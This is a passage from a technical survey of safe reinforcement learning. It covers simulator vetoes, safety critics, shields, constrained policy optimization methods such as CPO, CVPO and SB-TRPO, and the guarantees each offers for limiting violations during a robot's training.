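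A smaller update would not solve this. Any distribution that contains only safe controllers diverges from q by at least −log(s₀), where s₀ is the probability that q assigns to safe controllers. In this example s₀ is 0.75, so the divergence is at least 0.288 nats.

Exceeding the bound in this way harms the estimates less than an ordinary large step would. If 120 of 150 simulated rollouts from p are safe, those 120 are a fair, equally weighted sample from p′, and the learner loses only the unsafe rollouts. At a safe share of 0.05, though, only seven or eight rollouts would remain. The learner should also record that its real data come from p′, because an update that stays near those data may not stay near the policy that proposed them.

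### The cautious simulator

The claim that learning was safe depends on one assumption, that the simulator never passes a controller that is unsafe in the real world. Pecka and colleagues call such a simulator cautious. It may also reject some safe controllers, which wastes them but does no damage.

They suggest either making the simulator conservative by design, or adding noise to its inputs and outputs and using the worst-case check described earlier for unknowns such as grip. They expect this to work for most real systems, provided the simulator includes all the important interactions.

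That condition is hard to check. Simulating several friction values does not help if the real accident happens because a board in the pallet breaks and the simulated pallet is rigid. Testing the condition directly would mean running controllers on the real robot to see whether any that passed in simulation are unsafe, but the simulator was supposed to make such risky trials unnecessary. The experiment's 20 real trials are far too few for such a test.

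Some of the simulator's simplifications are known. In *Fast Simulation of Vehicles with Non-deformable Tracks*, Pecka, Zimmermann and Svoboda (2017) describe a track model that they had already used to find a policy for the real robot. The model cannot simulate grousers, the raised bars that give a track more grip, so the researchers increase the friction instead. They found this useful, but it isn't always cautious, because more friction makes the simulated robot less likely to slide and could hide a real slide off the edge of the pallet.

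The 2017 tests compared several track models with the real robot. The researchers' own model tied for the lowest orientation error on a ramp. In circular driving, a model that replaced each track with four wheels had less than a third of the position error of the researchers' model. The ramp result is more relevant because the pallet task needs no turning, but neither result shows whether unsafe controllers also fail in simulation. When tuning the models, the researchers ran each test drive three times, since the simulator's results vary between runs. This variation matters for a veto, because a controller that fails in 10% of simulated runs passes a single check 90% of the time, but would pass 20 checks in a row only 12% of the time.

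The search also makes the simulator's mistakes more common. Suppose one proposed controller in a thousand is unsafe but passes the simulator's check, and these controllers cross so quickly that each update doubles their odds. After ten updates, they make up about half of the proposals. The constraint does not counteract this, because it uses the same wrong labels as the veto. A simulator can therefore look accurate on random controllers and still be wrong about the ones the learner chooses.

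Pecka and colleagues accept a related trade-off. They replaced the learned Gaussian-process simulator of GPREPS with a physics simulator because it is difficult to give guarantees for a model learned from data alone. But they cannot easily update the physics simulator from real trials, so it would pass the same bad controller again after an accident. *SafeAPT* (2022) uses real trials to keep updating a safety model. The robot first learns a varied set of policies in simulation, and the simulated results provide the model's starting estimate. The method then chooses each real trial to earn a high reward within a safety limit. Its early choices still depend on the simulator, but later ones can account for the simulator's errors.

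No independent replication of the flipper experiment appears to exist, and the paper's first author, Martin Pecka, lists no repeat of it on his web page. He does list later work on simulation, including *Data-driven Policy Transfer with Imprecise Perception Simulation* (2018), and a doctoral thesis, *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, which he defended in 2021. Another thesis from the same university, *Robot Learning and Perception in Sensory Deprived Environment*, presents a constrained policy search method for crossing rough terrain. According to its abstract, the method prevents damage to the robot and speeds up convergence. The eight runs from 2016 do not clearly support the claim of faster convergence, since the unconstrained learners found high rewards quickly.

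### Safety critics

A robot without a trustworthy simulator can learn from experience which actions are dangerous. A safety critic is a learned function Q_C(s, a) that estimates the probability of a later failure if the agent takes action a in state s. The method in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* needs only a signal that a failure has happened. It checks single actions during a trial, whereas the pallet simulator checks a whole controller before the trial starts.

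The critic is trained to overestimate risk. Training raises its risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Actions that the policy is likely to choose but that have rarely been tried therefore get higher risk estimates than they would from the data alone.

Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the action's estimated risk, Q_C, is below a threshold. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so it still acts when every option looks dangerous. A walking robot in the middle of a fall can't just stay where it is, as a pallet robot can when its controller fails the check.

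The threshold depends on recent experience:

threshold = (1 − γ)( δ − failure rate in the previous round )

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate is above δ, the threshold is negative, so no estimated probability can pass and the agent always takes the least risky action it has drawn.

The researchers also limit the KL divergence between successive policies and prove an upper bound on each new policy's failure probability. The bound includes the critic's overestimation, the sampling error and a policy-change term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². If γ is 0.99, the KL limit is 0.01 and the average change in risk is 0.01 in the state where it is largest, the policy-change term is about 14. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound would guarantee nothing at these values unless the overestimation were large enough to offset that term.

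In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. Each result came from four runs with different random seeds. Failures still occurred with the limit set to zero because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limit, far more than the pallet robot's 20 real trials. Training the critic on recorded data beforehand could make it more accurate at the start.

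### Shields

A shield is a separate module that blocks or corrects unsafe actions. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, traces the use of shields in reinforcement learning to Alshiekh and colleagues. Their shield takes a simplified model of the environment and a formal statement of what must never happen, such as entering a forbidden area. It uses the model to work out what each action could lead to and blocks any action that would break the rule. If the model is accurate, the agent can explore without breaking the rule.

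Blocking every risky action is too strict when the requirement is a limit on expected cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) instead corrects the probabilities of the agent's actions. Its shield, ProSh, keeps a running budget of the expected cost the agent may still incur. A backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the agent's proposed probabilities would exceed the budget, the shield shifts probability toward the action the critic estimates to be safest.

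The two controllers from the first section show how this works if choosing a controller counts as one action. The fast controller has an expected cost of 0.5, the cautious one has a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.2. If the agent proposes to use the fast controller every time, the shield mixes in the cautious one with probability

(0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0) = 0.6

The best permitted policy therefore uses the fast controller with probability 0.4. A shield that blocks every action with any risk of an accident would allow only the cautious controller.

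ProSh needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the backup critic. If the largest error in the critic's estimates is Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most the starting budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.05, the second term is 10, equal to the cost limit in four of the six tasks the researchers tested. The error is hard to know, particularly early in training when the critic has seen little data. The researchers suggest keeping a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

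In those six simulated tasks, with three runs each, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout on the two speed tasks and after a few steps on the two tasks about driving in circles. On the two hardest tasks, where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. Only one of the other five methods was safer there, and it earned almost no reward. These tests support ProSh as a way to control expected cost during training, but they do not show that it prevents every accident, and its guarantee does not cover that either.

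Other checks start from existing safe behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses learned models to plan ahead and corrects the agent's actions when necessary. *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) trains one policy for the task and another only to prevent events such as falls, and uses a safety estimator to determine when to switch between them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lets the agent explore but switches to a conservative policy when necessary, with a proof of safety throughout learning. The table compares what the checks require and what their tests measured.

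| Check | What it must have | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious simulator, Pecka and colleagues | A simulator that never passes an unsafe controller | Safety in simulation; reward in 20 real trials |
| Safety critic, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* | A signal that a failure has happened | Failures during training in five simulated tasks |
| ProSh, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | A cost signal and an accurate backup critic | Average cost during training in six simulated tasks |
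| Planning, Gronauer and colleagues | Recorded data from a safe controller | Constraint violations, which were fewer than with comparable methods |
| Protective policy, Yu and colleagues | A safety estimator that still works in the new environment | Transfer to new conditions in five simulated problems |
| Conservative fallback, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | A conservative policy from a simulator or recorded data | Performance on benchmarks and on real hardware |

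Sauer classifies existing methods by whether they can train without a single violation. Very few can, and those need accurate knowledge of the environment. Some of them resemble the pallet veto, because they simulate an action and allow it only if the agent could still recover afterwards. Conservative safety critics reduce failures but count as unsafe in this classification because they learn partly from real failures. An engineer therefore has to decide whether simulator errors or failures during learning are easier to tolerate. For a single expensive robot, a simulator check is the better choice if the important physics is well understood, but real trials should still begin where a mistake does little damage.

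## The same bounds for neural-network policies

A pallet controller has six parameters, few enough for an upper-level policy to draw them all at once. The simulated humanoid robot in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) has a neural-network policy with about 9,000 parameters, and a Gaussian over them would have about 40 million variances and covariances. Methods for neural networks therefore usually add randomness to each action and adjust the network's parameters directly. CPO does this with the same three parts as constrained REPS, but it limits expected cost to d instead of limiting unsafe rollouts.

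### Predicting cost from the old policy's data

Before an update, the learner has data only from the old policy. CPO uses these data to estimate the cost advantage A_C(s, a). This is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy from s onwards. The expected cost of a new policy is then exactly

C(π_new) = C(π_old) + (1/(1 − γ)) Σ μ_new(s) π_new(a | s) A_C(s, a)

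where μ_new(s) is the share of time that the new policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. The learner does not know μ_new, so CPO uses μ_old instead. The resulting estimate, called a surrogate, needs only one importance weight per action, not a product of weights over the whole rollout. But it ignores how the new actions change which states come later.

Suppose a robot first decides whether to approach a ledge and then, if it is there, whether to jump. Every jump is an accident. The old policy does each with probability 0.1, so 1% of rollouts end in an accident. The new policy approaches with probability 0.13 and jumps with probability 0.2, an average change of about 0.008 nats. The surrogate counts the extra approaches at the old jumping rate and the extra jumps at the old approach rate, which gives 2.3%. The true share is 0.13 × 0.2, or 2.6%, because it also includes the accidents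 that need both changes.

Even with surrogates, optimising thousands of parameters exactly is impractical. CPO therefore treats reward and cost as linear in the parameter change x and the KL divergence as quadratic:

maximise gᵀx  subject to  c + bᵀx ≤ 0  and  ½ xᵀHx ≤ ε

Here g and b are the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, c = C(π_old) − d is the current excess over the limit, and H is the Fisher information matrix. The solution is

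x = (1/η) H⁻¹( g − λb )

The multipliers η and λ have the same meaning as in constrained REPS, and CPO also recomputes them at every update. With a single cost limit, both have a closed-form solution. CPO then shortens the step if it breaks the KL bound or the surrogate cost limit on the sampled data.

If the old policy is over its limit, removing the excess takes at least c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b) nats in this approximation. CPO switches to its recovery step when this minimum exceeds ε. For a plain table of controller probabilities, bᵀH⁻¹b is the variance of the safety label, so we can compare the formula with the exact values from earlier. Raising the safe share from 0.75 to 0.90 takes 0.060 nats by the formula, and the exact value is 0.072. Going from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 1.125 by the formula, and the exact value is 0.832. The approximation is good enough for small steps but can be too high or too low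 for large ones.

### How far over the limit one update can go

*Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a limit on the surrogate's error. Let A be the largest cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have on average in any single state. Replacing μ_new with μ_old then changes the sum by at most A times the total difference between the two state distributions. The paper shows that

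Σ | μ_new(s) − μ_old(s) | ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) TV

where TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the old policy's states. Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(ε/2). Combining these steps with the factor 1/(1 − γ) in front of the sum gives

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2ε) γA/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a changed action can affect all later states, and each of those states can affect the cost at all later steps. The next table compares the possible excess for ε = 0.01 and A = 1 with the highest total cost any policy can have if each step costs at most 1.

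| Discount factor γ | Highest possible total cost | Excess over the limit that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600 |

The guarantee is informative only for tasks with a short horizon, because above a γ of about 0.88 it allows an excess larger than any policy could produce. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995 and ε = 0.01, the values in the last row.

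A = 1 is a realistic choice. The earlier agent leaves its current room with probability 0.01 at each step. If each step in room B has a cost of 1, the agent starts in either room with equal probability, and γ = 0.99, its expected cost is 50. If a new policy leaves room A with probability 0.035 instead, a change of 0.0096 nats, then A is 0.83. The surrogate predicts a cost of 91.5 and the true cost is 72.7, but the theorem guarantees only that the cost is below about 1,230. Much of the gap between this bound and the true cost comes from Pinsker's inequality, but even with the exact TV the bound is about 300.

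A shrinks as the policies become more alike, because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. But A depends on the worst state, while the KL bound limits an average over states. In a state that accounts for one step in a thousand, the policy can change by 10 nats without pushing the average above 0.01.

The paper's abstract claims "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but the theorem does not provide them at the usual discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, keeping the worst-case excess below 1 would require limiting the information loss to about five billionths of a nat. The paper explains that a different update, which subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward and adds another to the predicted cost, has a strict guarantee but might take very small steps.

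In CPO's defence, the theorem explains why the surrogate is a sensible approximation, and the actual errors are much smaller than the worst case. In the ledge example, the surrogate missed the true accident rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The theorem also correctly indicates that smaller steps and shorter horizons reduce the risk. But it gives engineers no useful number for the chance of an accident after the next update, so the case for CPO depends on its experiments.

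### What CPO did in its own tests

The CPO experiments used two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running along a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up. A point mass and a four-legged robot, the ant, were trained on both tasks, and a humanoid was trained on Circle only. Each experiment used five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other agents.

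The main baseline was a running multiplier that used the same KL-bounded policy steps. CPO quickly brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. The running multiplier usually ended with a policy within the limit but exceeded it during training. On the ant's Circle task, the cost stayed near the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

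Fixed penalties did worse. On the same ant task, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 ignored the cost, and one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn reward.

Most of these curves, however, show the true cost plus a safety margin. The researchers trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, added this prediction to the cost, and used CPO to limit the sum. The true cost is never above this sum, so an agent exactly at the limit in the plots is safer than it looks. In the two ant tasks where they plotted the true cost, the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and without it the agent was still close to satisfying the limit.

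The results also depended on how the learner estimated the cost advantage. For the ant and the humanoid, one standard setting greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, so CPO took unsafe steps. In the CPO formula, an overestimated gradient b makes a small parameter change appear to remove all the excess cost. The researchers found a better setting by search. These tests are good evidence that CPO can stay near a limit throughout training, but they covered only a few tasks and used settings that suited them.

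### Reweighting actions and then fitting a network

CPO approximates the problem because it searches directly over network parameters. The exponential formula from REPS is still available if the learner first chooses action probabilities freely in each state. For given multipliers, the best ones are

π*(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) exp( ( A_R(s, a) − λA_C(s, a) )/η )

where A_R is the reward advantage. A network can then learn to imitate π*.

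*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduced FOCOPS. Wagner and colleagues describe it as solving almost the same problem as CPO over all action distributions, then projecting the solution back onto the network. FOCOPS needs only first derivatives, so it avoids the matrix H. But as Liu and colleagues point out, it adjusts its multipliers by gradient steps. Like any running multipliers, they can therefore lag behind the current policy. FOCOPS also needs fresh data from the current policy.

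Constrained variational policy optimization (CVPO), developed by Liu and colleagues, solves the convex dual at every update and can reuse old data. It alternates between two stages named after the steps of the expectation–maximisation algorithm in statistics.

In the E-step, the learner takes a batch of stored states and samples several actions in each. Two learned critics, Q_R and Q_C, estimate the future reward and cost of each action. The learner solves the dual for η and λ, then weights the actions by the formula above, with Q_R and Q_C in place of the advantages.

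The M-step trains the network by weighted maximum likelihood, as in the pallet experiment, to make the heavily weighted actions more probable. A second KL bound, smaller than the E-step's, limits how far the policy may move. For example, if the E-step raises an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 in every state, an M-step bound of 0.02 nats lets the network raise it only to about 0.6. Without the M-step bound, the network can overfit the current batch. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the agent violated its safety limit on one task and earned less reward on two others.

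The multipliers are provably unique if neither critic gives all actions the same value, some distribution within the KL bound meets the cost limit, and estimated reward is not proportional to estimated cost. If reward and cost were proportional, as they would be if every extra metre brought the same extra risk, an agent could reach the cost limit through many equally good distributions.

CVPO's guarantee for a single update is slightly weaker than CPO's because the M-step does not check the cost limit. This adds A/(1 − γ) to the worst-case excess over the limit. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and an M-step bound of 0.01, that excess is about 1,500 instead of 1,400.

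The earlier recovery argument, that a safe old policy stays within reach after a bad update, also has a gap. It uses the old policy's true cost, but the E-step evaluates an action by the cost of taking it once and then following the new policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the old policy has a cost of 9, the new one has a cost of 12, and costs build up evenly over time. With γ = 0.99, returning to the old policy's actions for one step lowers the estimate by only about 0.03, to 11.97. Because this estimate is still above the limit, the solver may find no safe distribution even though a safe policy is nearby.

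### CVPO's results

Liu and colleagues tested CVPO on five simulated tasks based on Safety Gym, with ten seeds each. A car had to drive in a circle within a safe strip. A point robot and a car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, which moved in the harder tasks. The researchers compared CVPO with three methods that reuse old data and adjust their multipliers by PID control, and with CPO and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, which need fresh data.

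CVPO met the limit more reliably than most of the other methods and with less variation. Over the last 20% of training, three quarters of its measured costs were below the limit. The researchers conclude that CVPO satisfies the constraint in each state, not just on average. That conclusion is too strong, because up to a quarter of the measurements could be above the limit, and the measurements don't show whether the constraint holds in each state.

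CVPO reached the same reward as earlier methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations. Much of this advantage probably comes from reusing data, since an agent that learns from fewer trials has fewer chances to violate the constraints. The paper gives no comparable figure for the other methods that reuse data, although its plots show CVPO ahead of those too. The experiments used shortened tasks and a fixed layout for the simpler goal tasks to speed up training, so the factor may not hold on the original benchmark.

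Using fewer trials takes more computation, because the E-step has to sample many actions and solve an optimisation problem before every update. This is worthwhile on a real robot, where a failed trial is much worse than an extra second of computing, but less so in a fast simulator.

### Choosing a mode and a control together

Some control tasks require a discrete choice and continuous settings at the same time. Driving a hybrid car, for example, involves choosing between electric and engine-assisted modes and dividing the power between the car's motors. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (Yan, 2026) extends CVPO to such actions.

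The E-step assigns one weight to each combination of mode and control, because a control that is safe in one mode may be dangerous in another. One part of the network chooses the mode, and another sets the controls for that mode. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is the sum of a term for the change in modes and a term for the average change in controls, so the M-step can limit each separately. A large change in the controls then doesn't reduce how much the modes can change.

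Yan also adds a check between the two stages. If the computed weights exceed the cost limit or the KL bound by more than a set tolerance, the learner keeps its old policy. This addresses the problem described earlier, where a solver with capped multipliers returns normal-looking weights that violate one of the limits. But the check relies on the cost critic, so it cannot detect when the critic underestimates the danger.

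Yan tested the method on four simulated tasks, including parking a car, with three cost limits for each. After 320,000 steps, the final policies had a mean cost within the limit in 10 of the 12 settings, and the highest mean reward in all 12. Of the other methods, a Lagrangian method met the limit most often, in 9 settings. In the two settings where Yan's method failed, the mean cost was 1.06 with a limit of 1.0, and 2.17 with a limit of 1.5. No method met the limit in the second of these.

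Some of the policies averaged in these means exceeded the cost limit. On one task with a limit of 1.0, the mean cost was 0.85 and the standard deviation over three training runs was 0.97. If all three policies had met the limit, the standard deviation would have been at most 0.26, so at least one exceeded it. The evaluation also removed the randomness from the policies, so the costs may differ from those of the random policies that collect training data.

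Removing the cost from the E-step turned 8 of the 12 settings from safe to unsafe by the same measure, and raised the mean cost on the parking task at the strictest limit from 1.06 to 51. This is strong evidence that the reweighting itself controls the cost. But on one other task the same change slightly lowered the mean cost, and three training runs are too few to explain why.

Yan also adapts CPO's theorem and acknowledges that the theorem depends on the largest change in any state, which the average KL bounds do not control.

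### CPO against Lagrangian methods

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They found that CPO, whose original paper had Achiam as first author, exceeded its cost limits on tasks where Lagrangian methods met them. Three years later, Liu and colleagues also found that CPO exceeded the limit on their goal and obstacle tasks, while the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO controlled the cost better. They suspect that CPO's approximations cause the violations.

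Wagner and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor of Safety Gym, with the cost limit set to zero. The table shows the average reward and cost of five methods over the last 50 training episodes and five seeds. In Point Goal, a simple robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot must stay below a speed limit.

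| Method | Car Circle: reward | Car Circle: cost | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Hopper Velocity: reward | Hopper Velocity: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 18 | 0.11 | 17 | 160 | 2.1 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 880 | 0.0 |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 88 | 970 | 0.093 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 3.9 | −2.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 | below 0.001 |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 18 | 860 | below 0.001 |

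CPO had a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks in the study, but its reward was negative on five of them. The cost limit probably explains the reversal. At a limit of zero, almost any violation puts CPO into its recovery step, which ignores reward. With a positive limit, CPO's updates instead aim to keep the cost right at the limit, where any error in the surrogate or the cost estimate can push it over.

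A zero limit also causes problems for Lagrangian methods. The measured cost is never below zero, so the multiplier can only grow. Wagner and colleagues explain that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's initial value. A low value allows unsafe behaviour for a long time, and a high one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

Ranking these methods without stating the limit therefore makes little sense. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for the existing methods, costs on the easier tasks rose towards the new limit without much gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward improved modestly and safety clearly fell. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks at either limit.

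### Repairs to the update

Most recent fixes try to correct one of two problems. The update either uses too much of its KL bound on cost or approaches the limit with estimates that are too optimistic.

SB-TRPO, the method of Wagner and colleagues, addresses the first problem by requiring only a fixed share β of the attainable cost reduction. Its practical version computes two steps of the permitted size, one that raises reward the most and one that lowers cost the most, and mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With β = 0.75, the mixture must lower the cost by 1.5. The cost step therefore gets a weight of (1 + 1.5)/(1 + 2), or 83%, and the reward step gets 17%. If the reward step alone lowered the cost by 1.5, the agent would take it unchanged.

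If two steps each satisfy the quadratic form of the KL bound, a mixture of them does too. The mixture is not, in general, the best possible step, but it avoids a numerically fragile calculation. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's updates mostly pointed about 60 to 70 degrees away from the reward gradient, so they still raised the reward. The updates of CPO and C-TRPO were mostly at 90 degrees or more, which suggests that both methods spent much of training in recovery.

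The results in the table fit this explanation. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO had the lowest cost of the five methods and far more reward than CPO. On Point Goal, it earned a positive reward, but its cost was 18 against CPO's 9.3, so the gain in reward came with more violations. Changing β between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward against safety almost linearly. SB-TRPO is therefore a better compromise for an engineer who wants both, but if reward does not matter, CPO is safer on some tasks. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when deploying the finished policy.

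C-TRPO, from *Embedding Safety into RL* by Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), addresses the approach to the limit. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that grows near the cost limit, so that the region of permitted steps contains only safe policies. A logarithmic barrier shows the principle. If u is the distance to the limit before the update and u′ the distance after it, the extra term could be

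u′/u − log(u′/u) − 1

Halving the distance adds 0.193, whether from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. The term goes to infinity as u′ approaches zero. With a total bound of 0.01, one update can use up at most about 13% of the remaining distance. As long as its cost estimates are correct, the agent can approach the limit but not exceed it.

The zero limit in the table is a poor test of this idea. A policy with any cost already exceeds it, so the barrier has no safety margin to maintain, and C-TRPO falls back on the same kind of recovery phase as CPO. Its low rewards there do not show how it performs with a positive limit and a safe starting policy.

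When a policy exceeds its cost limit, *CSPO* looks for the smallest parameter change that would bring it back within the limit. To a first approximation, the size of that change is the excess cost divided by the size of the cost gradient. If noise halves the estimated size of the gradient, the step is twice as long as necessary.

Underestimated costs are harder to notice. The optimisation bias described earlier applies here too, because choosing actions with underestimated costs improves the policy's score. The true cost can then exceed the limit while the estimate stays below it. MICE, a recent method, corrects for these underestimates. "Constrained Policy Optimization" adds an extra cost for predicted danger, which has a similar effect, although the paper introduces it as a general safety margin.

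None of the other repairs corrects a biased cost estimate. With one, SB-TRPO would measure its required cost reduction incorrectly, and C-TRPO would put its barrier in the wrong place. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients cause much of the remaining danger for all methods on the hard tasks. Better estimates may therefore help more than another way of combining reward and cost.

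### Violations before training ends

A low final cost does not show that learning was safe. Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration out of their study. They trained each agent for 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If an agent on Point Goal had averaged its final cost of 18 per episode from the beginning, it would have accumulated a total cost of about 360,000 over training.

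The learning curves in Yan's study show that violations can return. On two of the four tasks, the cost was high at first and mostly settled after about 120,000 steps. On a third, spikes recurred until the end. On the parking task with the strictest limit, the average cost was below the limit at several earlier points, then rose above it between about 140,000 and 160,000 steps, as the agent learned to earn much more reward. The running multiplier in the CPO experiments failed in a similar way when the ant learned to run.

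A policy that has been safe for a long time can therefore become unsafe when it learns a new skill, because the costs measured earlier came from different behaviour. An engineer can save earlier policies and test them separately, so that the finished robot can use a safe one if the last one fails, but this doesn't protect the robot while it is still learning.

Of the studies here, Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm done by learning, because they plot reward against the cumulative number of violations. By that measure, reusing data and solving for the multipliers at each update appear to help a great deal. But the total still grows throughout training, and CVPO does not limit it in advance.

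## Staying safe over the whole learning run

To limit the total harm of a training run in advance, a method needs a guarantee about the policies it runs during learning, not just the final one. Researchers have proved several kinds of guarantee, and some still allow a great deal of harm.

### Five guarantees

Write C_k for the expected cost of the policy that the learner runs in episode k, and d for the cost limit. Roughly from weak to strong, the guarantees are:

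- Convergence to a safe policy: C_k eventually settles at or below d. Earlier policies may do any amount of harm.
- Slowly growing violation with offsetting: the sum of C_k − d over T episodes grows more slowly than T, for instance like √T. Episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it.
- Slowly growing violation without offsetting: the sum of max(0, C_k − d) grows more slowly than T, so a safe episode can't make up for an unsafe one.
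- Zero violation on average: the mean of C_k over the run is at most d.
- Safety in every episode: with high probability, C_k ≤ d for every k from the first episode on.

The table applies the two sums to four invented learners. Each runs 10,000 episodes, and the limit on the unsafe share is 0.2.

| Unsafe share of the learner's policies | Total violation with offsetting | Total violation without offsetting |
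|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 0.05 and 0.35 | 0 | 750 |
| Starts at 0.5, and the excess shrinks like 1/√k | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 for 100 episodes, then 0.19 | −69 | 30 |
| Always 0.19 | −100 | 0 |

The alternating learner and the earlier one whose running multiplier made it swing both have zero violation on average, but neither improves. The learner with the shrinking excess improves, but its average stays slightly above the limit. Requiring zero violation on average is therefore not strictly stronger than requiring violation to grow slowly without offsetting.

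Only the last learner is safe in every episode. CPO's bound for a single update does not guarantee this, because it only limits how far a policy can exceed d. An episode counts as safe based on its expected cost, so accidents can still happen, and the last learner has about 1,900 of them. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, argue that limiting expected cost is not enough when a single violation can cause damage, and require safety at every step.

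### Two worlds and one fatal button

Safety from the first episode requires prior knowledge. For example, a robot might have two buttons, one harmless and one that destroys it. If nothing it can observe before its first press shows which is which, it needs prior knowledge to choose safely.

Let p be the probability that the robot presses A first. It has the same information in both worlds, so p is the same in both. The robot's risk is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so at least one of these is 0.5 or more. No learner can keep the risk below 0.5 in both worlds, even with a better algorithm or a faster computer.

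If the robot also has a button C that it knows is harmless, it can stay safe by pressing C. But if it may take no risk, it must press C forever and never learns about A or B. A limit of 0.2 on expected cost lets it press A with probability 0.2 and C otherwise. It then takes five episodes on average to press A and find out which world it is in, though in one of the worlds pressing A destroys it. A limit on expected cost is therefore suitable when someone can repair the damage.

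Gradual warning signs also help. If the robot can measure its tilt, and small changes in its behaviour change the tilt only slightly, it can detect the danger before it topples. It can't do this with a label that only records whether an accident happened.

### What the methods assume instead

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safety without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. They assume a rough model of the environment with a known error bound, and at least one policy that stays below the cost limit, with some slack, in every environment within that bound.

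Checking every such environment is impossible, so they draw a finite number at random and require the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in each. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the real environment. With four state variables and plausible values for the other quantities, their formula requires about 490,000 sampled environments for 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer are enough in practice, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

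Murali and colleagues assume that the robot starts in states known to be safe and that safety changes from place to place no faster than a known rate. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) assumes a known policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin. Its method does not need a model or a limit on how fast safety changes, but it works only for finitely many states and actions.

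These assumptions give the learner grounds to treat some behaviour as safe before trying it. The methods below differ in how they use these assumptions.

### Aiming below the limit

If a learner's policy can exceed its target by at most a known margin m, setting the target to d − m instead of d keeps the policy within the limit d. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) tightens the constraint this way. The error shrinks with more data, so a smaller m is enough.

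In the two-controller example, tightening the limit from 0.20 to 0.18 lowers the best probability of the fast controller from 0.40 to 0.36 and the expected distance from 2.40 to 2.36 metres. The 0.04-metre loss is the safety multiplier times the margin, 2 × 0.02. This method needs slack in the original constraint because the tightened limit must still be achievable.

Bai and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for zero violation and a reward within x of the best grows roughly like 1/x². In the best earlier result, it grew like 1/x⁵. Halving x therefore takes about 4 times as many samples, compared with 32 times under the earlier result.

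The result covers the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, which it computes from an average over all its updates. It does not guarantee safety during data collection. The algorithm needs a generative model, which returns a possible next state for any given state and action. A simulator can do this, but a real robot cannot start a trial from an arbitrary state, such as halfway through a fall.

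### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

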